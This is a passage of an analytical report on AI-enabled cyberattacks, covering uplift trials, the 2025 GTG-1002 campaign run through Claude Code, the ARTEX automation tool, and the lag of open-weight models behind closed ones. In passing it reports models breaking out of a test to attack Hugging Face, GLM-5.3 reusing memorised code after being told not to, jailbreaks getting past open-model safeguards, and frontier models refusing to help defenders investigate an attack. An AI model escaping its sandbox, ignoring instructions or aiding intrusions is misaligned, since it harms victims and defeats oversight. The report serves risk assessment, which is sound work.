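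### The trial with 157 people

Developers usually check for misuse with automated tests, experts who try to draw out dangerous behaviour, or human uplift trials, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Only the uplift trials compare people who have AI with people who don't.

The largest public trial of this kind for cyberattacks was run by RAND, an American research organisation, for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half, chosen at random, could use leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude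 Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other half worked without AI.

The challenges formed three attack chains. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. On the harder chains, AI didn't help, because nearly everyone failed with or without it. Most estimates of AI's effect on completing a whole chain were not statistically significant.

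AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, but helped less with later steps. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though chance could explain both figures. Safeguards slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of that half had to follow up three or more times.

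In a trial of this size, an insignificant result doesn't rule out a sizeable gain. With about 78 people in each group, chance can produce a gap of up to 16 percentage points between the two completion rates, by the usual 95% standard. The margin is wider for novices, who were only part of each group. The harder chains give even less information about uplift, because almost everyone in both groups failed, which shows only that the chatbots of 2025 weren't enough.

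### The same challenges with an agent

The trial's results were out of date by the time RAND published them in May 2026. In June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had solved all of the same challenges using models available in April. Each challenge took under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used plain prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only to get around frozen processes. People in the trial had eight hours and almost never finished the harder challenges.

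The models had improved, but people were also using them differently. A participant with a chatbot had to read its advice, type the commands and work out which part of the result mattered, which novices do badly. An agent does all of this itself. The retest had no control group, but it hardly needed one, because the trial had already shown how people did on the same challenges without an agent.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Novices used to need attack code from someone more skilled, even for known flaws. The researchers note that installing Claude Code may still deter some people, though a chatbot can talk them through it. A larger uncertainty is whether novices could break into a company that watches its network. The retest is strong evidence that a novice can now break into a neglected machine,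 but much weaker evidence about such a company, because nobody was defending the targets.

Skilled people may gain even more from AI. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 73.3% of the AI-assisted teams completed one, compared with 46% of the others. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the benefits went mainly to experienced teams, while less skilled ones did worse.

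RAND found a larger gain for novices, but on an easy chain. Hack The Box built its challenges for experts, who can tell when an agent is heading the wrong way on a hard problem. The competition is also weaker evidence than RAND's trial, because nothing suggests that the company assigned teams to use AI at random. Teams that arrived with a working agent were probably stronger to begin with, so some of the 27-point gap would probably have existed without AI.

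### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real attackers also moved from chatbots to agents. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that until 2025, documented misuse mostly involved using AI as an assistant for tasks such as improving phishing messages, speeding up malware development, translating and researching targets. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers had Claude do most of the hands-on work.

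*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the group Anthropic calls GTG-1002 carried out its attacks. The attackers connected Claude Code to freely available security-testing tools so it could run them itself. Claude scanned dozens of internet-facing services, exploited a flaw in a web server, collected login keys from inside the network and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. It changed its approach when it encountered unexpected systems, and it packaged tens of thousands of internal records. People set the overall direction and controlled the final download. The group broke into government and critical-infrastructure networks in several countries.

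The individual techniques were ordinary. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK, and the campaign used 30 techniques from it, about as many as dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rates as medium-risk. A well-staffed group could have done the same by hand, so AI mainly saved labour and time. Nobody outside the group knows how much it saved, because they don't know how many people the group would have needed without AI or how many targets it would have given up. The campaign is some evidence against the 2025 estimates that AI would hinder the best spies, because these attackers evidently found it worth using.

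A few months later, Bengio and colleagues still judged in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that fully "autonomous attacks remain limited". AI could help at many steps of an attack but could not reliably carry out a long one without people, as TechInformed reported. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors. The 2025 campaign fits this judgement reasonably well, since people kept control of the most consequential decisions. Less than a year after the report, two models solved AISI's Zero Energy range with no human guidance, so the judgement no longer held for what models can do. That result does not show whether attackers had started to use AI without human guidance.

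### The 832 banned accounts

One campaign can't show what typical misuse looks like, so Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched 13,873 actions to the ATT&CK catalogue.

| What the attackers used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
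| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Switching off or bypassing security tools | 55% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to build and disguise their tools, and few used it to direct an attack in progress. The 54 accounts that used it to move through a network had by far the highest average risk score, at 56.4 compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

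These scores run from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how far the model could help with the request, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm. Anthropic rated 33% of accounts medium-risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. Requests to develop malware and other tools fell by 12% and phishing requests by 8.6%, while requests to map user accounts rose by 8.9%. Attackers usually map accounts after getting into a system, so the shift suggests that more of them were using Claude during live break-ins.

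The analysis also offers some evidence that AI raises attackers' skill. An attacker's apparent skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. The typical account used 16 techniques, a range that Guru and colleagues say might have pointed to a well-resourced group five years earlier. But asking Claude for a technique is easier than using it successfully against a real company, and the analysis has no comparison group of attackers without AI.

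The jump from 33% to 56% needs similar care. Part of the score reflects how much the model can help, so scores can rise when Anthropic releases a better model, even if attackers achieve nothing more. Claude itself graded the attackers' skill. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the increase, and they included only accounts with enough detail to classify. They also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but the figures they cite are shares, not counts. The safest conclusion is that the people Anthropic caught were asking for more dangerous help than before.

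### ARTEX and the autumn of 2026

Much of the alarm in autumn 2026 was about a program called ARTEX, not a new model. ARTEX connects a language model to hacking tools so that the model can pursue a goal the user describes in ordinary words. It is meant for penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone attack its systems to find weaknesses. A Chinese security engineer published it for free that summer, and attackers were using it by August.

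The FBI warned on 13 November that criminals and states were using ARTEX, a tool that automates cyberattacks, against government agencies and dozens of critical sectors, as Greig reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026). Some attackers had gone from picking a target to holding administrator-level access in under three hours. The FBI also said that people with minimal technical expertise could use ARTEX to run complex attacks on many targets at once. If so, it increases both the number of attackers and the number of attacks each can attempt.

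The FBI's examples include attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, according to the alert's text in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Greig also links the tool to attacks on Japanese financial institutions, and reports that the attacks caused national scandals in both countries. In another FBI example, attackers compromised a backup service from ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Microsoft attributed that attack to Chinese state-backed hackers. The attackers may have broken into far fewer systems than they tried, but the figure shows how many organisations a single campaign can now target.

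Amazon found a group that used ARTEX to steal login details for paid AI services, then used those services to search for more, Greig reports. The cost of computing usually limits large campaigns, but the victims were paying for it here, which cut the group's own costs to almost nothing.

The developer took ARTEX down in October, saying that malicious users had abused it and denying responsibility for their crimes, but copies and a commercial version remained. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that researchers counted 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the takedown. Some panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count measures the tool's spread, not the number of attackers.

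#### The attack on the European Commission

The European Commission detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October and confirmed it publicly four weeks later. A spokesman called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). For more than ten days, the attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services.

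The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, so its response may have caused some of the disruption. Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff in general, though the Commission notified some affected individuals. The Commission knew of no ransom demand. POLITICO reported that the EU's cybersecurity team had identified ARTEX, but the Commission did not name the tool.

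It is hard to say how much AI added. Attackers had already breached the Commission twice that year before ARTEX was published, in January through flaws in Ivanti software and in March through the Commission's cloud systems. A capable group could evidently get in without ARTEX, but the Commission has not published enough to show whether the October attackers could have done so.

#### Official warnings

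The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, describes a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving ARTEX and similar tools. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the intruders a foothold for later use.

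The FBI widened its own warning on 5 December. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described ARTEX as one example of a broader shift toward "largely automated" attacks, and reported that campaigns since at least October had targeted governments, police and other critical sectors around the world. ("Super intelligence" is the term an executive order requires US agencies to use for AI.) The FBI named no victims or culprits, but CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, had said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

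In the "largely automated" attacks, people still pick the targets and supervise the work, according to ThreatRoundup. The spies of 2025 did the same, but they had to assemble their own software, whereas the autumn attackers used software that anyone could download.

### Old weaknesses and new speed

The NCSC found that these attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the hacking tools the agents ran gave a typical attacker no new capability. The FBI stressed how much people with little expertise could now do. The two agencies are considering attackers with different levels of skill. ARTEX gives speed and reach to someone who already knows how to use the standard tools, and may make attacks possible for someone who doesn't.

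The NCSC said the new tools are faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working by hand, and that they learn from failures immediately. Martin quotes its example of a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years but that an attacker can now find in minutes. The script at the wholesaler, with its stored password, is that kind of weakness. It was always dangerous, but an attacker had to decide that a small supplier was worth an evening's search. When the search costs a few dollars and runs unattended, small and careless organisations are no longer protected by seeming not worth the effort.

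The NCSC more or less predicted this in 2025, when it forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, which would increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. It also expected only highly capable states to have the resources to build their own AI models for attacks, and everyone else to use off-the-shelf ones, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. If Microsoft is right about ConnectWise, even state-backed hackers now find a free tool good enough for some tasks.

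The attackers did well using old weaknesses and mostly ran ARTEX on cheap Chinese models, so withholding the newest frontier model would have prevented few of these attacks. But a developer deciding on a release can learn little from the autumn reports about what would happen if the same people had a model that also found zero-days reliably.

### Why the reports seemed to conflict

In September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June without any comparable rise in attacks. Martin reported that on 3 November vendors were discovering far more flaws, but experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match. The NCSC reported its "marked rise" three weeks later.

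The NCSC dated the start of that rise to September, so the attacks were already under way when the reassuring statements appeared. Much of what changed in November was how much the public knew. The FBI published its ARTEX alert on the 13th, and the Commission confirmed its October attack on the 19th. Victims often need weeks to work out what happened, and they have reasons to keep quiet in the meantime. The Commission's spokesman, for example, said that publicising its defensive measures could have made them less effective.

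The statements were also about different things. Officials on 3 November were comparing all exploitation with a surge in newly discovered flaws, while the NCSC on 24 November was describing AI-assisted attacks. Those attacks could rise sharply and still be few compared with the flaws that vendors were fixing. Some AI-assisted attacks may also have replaced ones that the same criminals would otherwise have made by hand, in which case total attacks would have risen by less than AI-assisted ones. Public accounts of the NCSC's warning include no figures that would settle this.

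### What investigators can and cannot see

Linking an attack to AI often depends on circumstantial signs. The FBI lists rapid bursts of traffic, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords. Some attackers also leave the word "artex" in their file names. A careful attacker can remove such labels, which would lead officials to underestimate the use of AI in attacks. Ordinary automated scanning also produces bursts of traffic, which could lead them to overestimate it. Agents can also make attacks harder to trace by building on each other's work. In RAND's retest, one model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target.

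The public may also be too quick to blame AI. In mid-November, within days of the FBI's alert, Microsoft 365 went down, a rare nationwide order grounded aircraft in the United States for hours, and customers of several large banks had trouble with their services. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials did not link any of these outages to ARTEX and that technical faults explained several of them, so a count of AI attacks based on that week's headlines would have been much too high.

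The most detailed evidence comes from companies reporting their own findings. Anthropic described GTG-1002 and the banned accounts, Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack, and Amazon traced the stolen AI logins. These companies are best placed to report because they hold the records, but outsiders can rarely check their conclusions. Each company also sees only part of the activity. If Anthropic bans an attacker who then downloads an open-weight model, the attacker can continue without appearing in Anthropic's data.

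Successful attacks are also the most likely to be missing from these figures, since a spy who used an AI agent to copy data without being detected would not be counted. The NCSC says that current tools are noisy and easy to detect, though future ones may not be, and the FBI adds that defenders struggle to keep up even when they are alerted. Known attacks therefore come disproportionately from noisy tools and careless users.

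## Estimating how soon the same capability is free to download

When a developer restricts its own model, the protection lasts only until others offer the same ability with fewer restrictions. According to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said in June 2026 that they expected advanced hacking abilities to be broadly available within the year, despite AI companies' efforts to restrict them.

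### How an ability spreads

Rival developers can build an equally good model independently, helped by published research and by knowing that it can be done. They can also use a shortcut called distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many requests and trains its own model to imitate the answers. If the answers include records of an agent working through a task, the new model can learn the method as well as the solution. But it can't copy answers that the stronger model's filters blocked.

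Either kind of developer may then publish the weights. Attackers who don't want to wait can buy access to a closed model from an unauthorised reseller, who passes their requests through accounts registered under other names. Prices also fall, so a student may be able to afford an attack that only a rich group could have afforded a year earlier.

These routes differ a good deal in which safeguards survive.

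| Route | Safeguards that survive |
|---|---|
| A rival offers its own closed model | Whatever the rival chooses to build |
| A developer distils the model | Perhaps some habits of refusal, copied along with the answers |
| A developer publishes the weights | Refusal training, until a user removes it |
| A reseller sells access | Refusals, filters and monitoring, but a ban hits the reseller's account and the attacker can find another |
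| The price of a closed model falls | All of them |

Attackers often don't need to remove an open-weight model's refusal training, because they can leave their malicious purpose out of the request. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's counterpart to AISI, tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used published methods of bypassing refusals. But it never refused during ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no malicious purpose.

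Z.ai said it had added several layers of protection to the next version, GLM-5.3, including systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). These systems protect Z.ai's own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI's results for the previous version are consistent with theirs.

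### How AISI measures the lag

The calculation itself is a subtraction:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the earliest closed model that scores about as well

The hard part is deciding which open and closed models score about equally well. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI gave two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 narrow tasks that it had also given to older closed models. Each model had five attempts at each task.

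GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. But the hardest level had only eight tasks, so one more or one fewer success would change a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

The lag was longer on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with 32 steps. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyberattacks even when new. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer simulated networks to test on. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill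 or because it failed to stay on track through a long task.

AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months is the spread between these two results, which come from different kinds of test, so the next model could easily fall outside it. Developers also release models only every few months, which makes any single estimate uncertain by a month or so.

CAISI reached a similar answer by another method. It combines several benchmarks into one scale, on which each task has a difficulty and each model an ability, and 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten:

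odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2's cyber ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, which again makes the lag four months. GLM-5.2 was further behind in overall ability, where it was closer to GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

#### A shorter lag with the same gap in ability

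AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The fall to 4 to 7 months may reflect faster progress at the frontier rather than open models catching up, because a lag in months depends on both how fast the frontier moves and how far behind the open models are.

AISI's estimates of the cyber time horizon allow a rough check on whether open models are catching up. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. A lag of 8 months, the middle of the 2025 range, was then one doubling, so the best closed models could handle tasks about twice as long as the best open ones could. By February 2026, the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months. A lag of 5.5 months, the middle of the new range, is about 1.2 doublings, so closed models could still handle tasks a little more than twice as long. On these figures, open models had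 gained no ground in ability, but defenders had less time to prepare because both open and closed models were improving faster.

### The open models that followed

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, launched Kimi K3, and AISI and CAISI tested it together before Moonshot published the weights. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The best American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Those models exploited an average of 20 of the 41 flaws to run any code they chose, while Kimi K3 did not manage this with any of them.

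On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This comparison is tentative because the testers could run only a few of their usual tests on Kimi K3 and had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards.

"Significantly below the frontier" describes a gap in ability, but defenders need to know how long the gap will last. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, averaged 16 steps on the same range. By that comparison, Kimi K3 was about five months behind, well within AISI's usual range for that lag. Moonshot then published the weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports.

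#### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. In late September, a little over five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself, and that the models Anthropic had tried to give defenders a head start against "have now arrived". AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos. It also reports an American government estimate that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind the leading systems.

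Other tests show a bigger difference. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but lost at building exploits (54.4% to 78.0%). Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical set.

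Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's combined index of cyber benchmarks. A lag of six or seven months in August puts it level with frontier models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, so by that index no open model had yet matched Mythos Preview. Most of the tests in the index involve writing exploits, where Z.ai's figures also show GLM-5.3 well behind. Anthropic's result of 12% against 14% is an exception. An open model can thus match the frontier at finding flaws while still half a year behind at exploiting them.

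#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most recent result, from 8 December 2026, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It compares Moonshot's newest open model with a closed model from June on three new ranges that are better secured than the old ones. On one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 finished 2, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model finished Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6 Astra had solved in every completed run.

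With ten attempts each, scores of 3 and 2 can't show which model is better, but they suggest that the two have similar abilities. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, adds that every machine in this range had real-time antivirus and that weaker login methods were disabled. The best free model can therefore get past some of the precautions that official guidance recommends.

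The lag was four months when Moonshot launched the model in October and five when it published the weights for download in November. AISI says the gap has "broadly held".

| Open-weight model | Source of the estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 70 narrow tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | The Last Ones | Nearly 7 months |
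| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several benchmarks combined | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | AsiaOne, citing the US government | Cyber ability | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Epoch AI's index | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Three new ranges | 4 months to launch, 5 to weights |

4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a copy of the researcher Jack Clark's newsletter, describes an earlier time-horizon study, which estimated that the older GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind. All these figures fall between 4 and 7 months, even though the testers used different tasks and scales. This agreement makes the range more believable than AISI's two models alone would.

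### What an open model costs to run

AISI also compared the costs of two pairs of models, using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A criminal with $1,000 could attempt 80 such tasks with Opus 4.5 and about 3,600 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

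Low prices partly make up for low reliability because an attacker can afford more attempts. Faisal reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 per successful run in AISI's December test.

Harder tasks still cost more. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to write working exploits for Firefox at roughly $1,000 each. That is too much for a prank, but the gang that attacked the dialysis wholesaler would have paid it to save its programmer four weeks of work.

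Downloading the weights is free, but running them privately costs money. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on powerful data-centre chips in the cloud, and AISI's figures are the developers' advertised prices, not the cost of renting such machines. An attacker who wants the low price may have to use the model through its developer or another hosting company, which can see the requests and could close the account. Complete privacy is most practical for a group with enough work to keep its own machines busy.

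### How much distillation explains

In June 2026, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had illegally distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026).

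Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

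How much Chinese companies depend on distillation affects what a developer gains by holding a model back. If they depend mostly on distillation, withholding a model also denies them training material, so the lag should be longer for withheld models than for public ones. If they depend mostly on their own research, withholding a model should make little difference to the lag.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, but by Anthropic's own account, an open model from Z.ai came close to it within about five months. This is some evidence that Z.ai did not need large numbers of Mythos Preview's answers. But GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at AISI's tests, was on public sale for much of that time, so Z.ai could have learned from that model's answers instead.

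Kimi K3's weakness at exploits is some evidence on the other side. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain it. That is plausible if the public versions of American models refused to write complete exploits, leaving Moonshot with little to copy. But a company doing all its own research could also find exploits the hardest skill to teach. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* credits the later model's progress to a large increase in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot would have had to do real work of its own for this training, but it could have distilled as well. There is too little public evidence to say what share of the progress came from copying.

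### A forecast for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models lag by AISI's 4 to 7 months, one of similar ability would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. With the longer lag of 2025, 6 to 10 months, it would appear between mid-May and mid-September. Both ranges fall in 2027, which is also when the NCSC expects such a model.

The estimate depends as much on the starting date as on the lag. GPT-6.2 Astra could take over Zero Energy, but so could GPT-6 Astra, which had been out since September. A company worried about that ability should therefore count from September, which gives an estimate of January to April 2027 for a free model that can do the same. Free models that match GPT-6.2 Astra's higher speed and lower cost would come later.

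An open model will also probably succeed once before it succeeds reliably. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts only three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had done so three times in ten. A defender who waits for an open model to score 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy may wait too long.

Some of the lag has usually passed before most defenders can use the closed model. If a developer limits a model to selected organisations for two months, a firm like the wholesaler has two months less to use it before attackers have something similar. The forecast is therefore most useful to people who write widely used software, because they tend to get access first.

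### Why the next lag may be different

A sudden jump in the capability of closed models should lengthen the lag. If closed models are 50 points ahead on some scale and open models gain 10 points a month, open models will take five months to match them. If the next closed model is a further 30 points ahead, matching it will take eight months, unless open developers speed up.

AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so open models progressing at the old rate would have needed about a year to match it. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview much sooner on several tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos Preview's successor on AISI's ranges. The Mythos Preview jump evidently gave defenders less time than the trend suggested,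 but this is only one case.

Access to computing power could have the opposite effect. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3. Both companies made large gains within a few months through further training. If GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities depend on a much larger base model, open developers may need far more chips to reproduce them, and the lag could grow. If those abilities come mainly from further training, the lag could shrink.

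#### Unequal testing

AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. An attacker with the weights can go further and retrain the model for hacking. OpenAI tried this on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, using capture-the-flag challenges for hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. This kind of test comes closest to what a determined group could do. CAISI, by contrast, tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training intact.

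Some errors make open models look better than they are. AsiaOne reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, which let it reach right answers without solving the problem. The model may do worse on new flaws than on old ones, as GPT-6 Astra did, so the real lag could be longer than measured.

#### Developers who hold back

Every estimate of the lag depends on someone continuing to publish weights, which is a business decision that can change. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. A company willing to delay release for two weeks on safety grounds may be willing to delay longer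 in the future.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. AISI still found the model as good as Mythos 5 at attacking whole networks, and the model refused no requests. Such attacks involve finding passwords and moving between machines, which may require little of the exploit-writing ability that Moonshot reduced. It is also unclear how much of that ability an attacker could restore by retraining the model.

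Governments may act too. Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). American rules could not easily stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, and nobody can recall weights that are already published. If all Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models, attackers could still try to use those models as paid services, but the companies could at least monitor use and ban people.

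### What defenders get from open weights

Open weights have benefits, including some for security. Organisations can run the model on their own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it not to change or disappear. The wholesaler's administrator, for instance, could have a private model search every script on the network for stored passwords without showing them to an outside company. Researchers also need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's.

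Refusals are a problem for defenders because investigating an attack can look much like planning one. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, American frontier models declined to help with the investigation. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Z.ai has also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos calls this overstated and says the industry shouldn't publish dangerous abilities at all. He says hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face is a poor example of a typical victim, since it has more AI expertise than almost any hospital.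 But its case shows that a closed model's safeguards can hinder a defender during an attack. Vetted access could fix this only for defenders who had arranged it beforehand.

The arrival of a capable open model doesn't bring an immediate disaster either. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold set by Mythos Preview, and that little had visibly changed in the month since GLM-5.3's weights came out. Lambert thought an accidental release of Mythos Preview itself would have sped up existing trends without a sudden jump in risk. People gave the name "Black October" to the run of critical flaws in widely used software that followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it.

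A month was too short a test, because attackers need time to build tools around a new model and victims are slow to report attacks. Official warnings about ARTEX and similar tools, many of them running on cheap open models, came only in November. Lambert's distinction is still useful, because the open-weight lag determines when attackers can get an ability, and the damage depends on how many flaws are still unpatched when they start to use it.

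## Comparing that with how fast defenders can fix software

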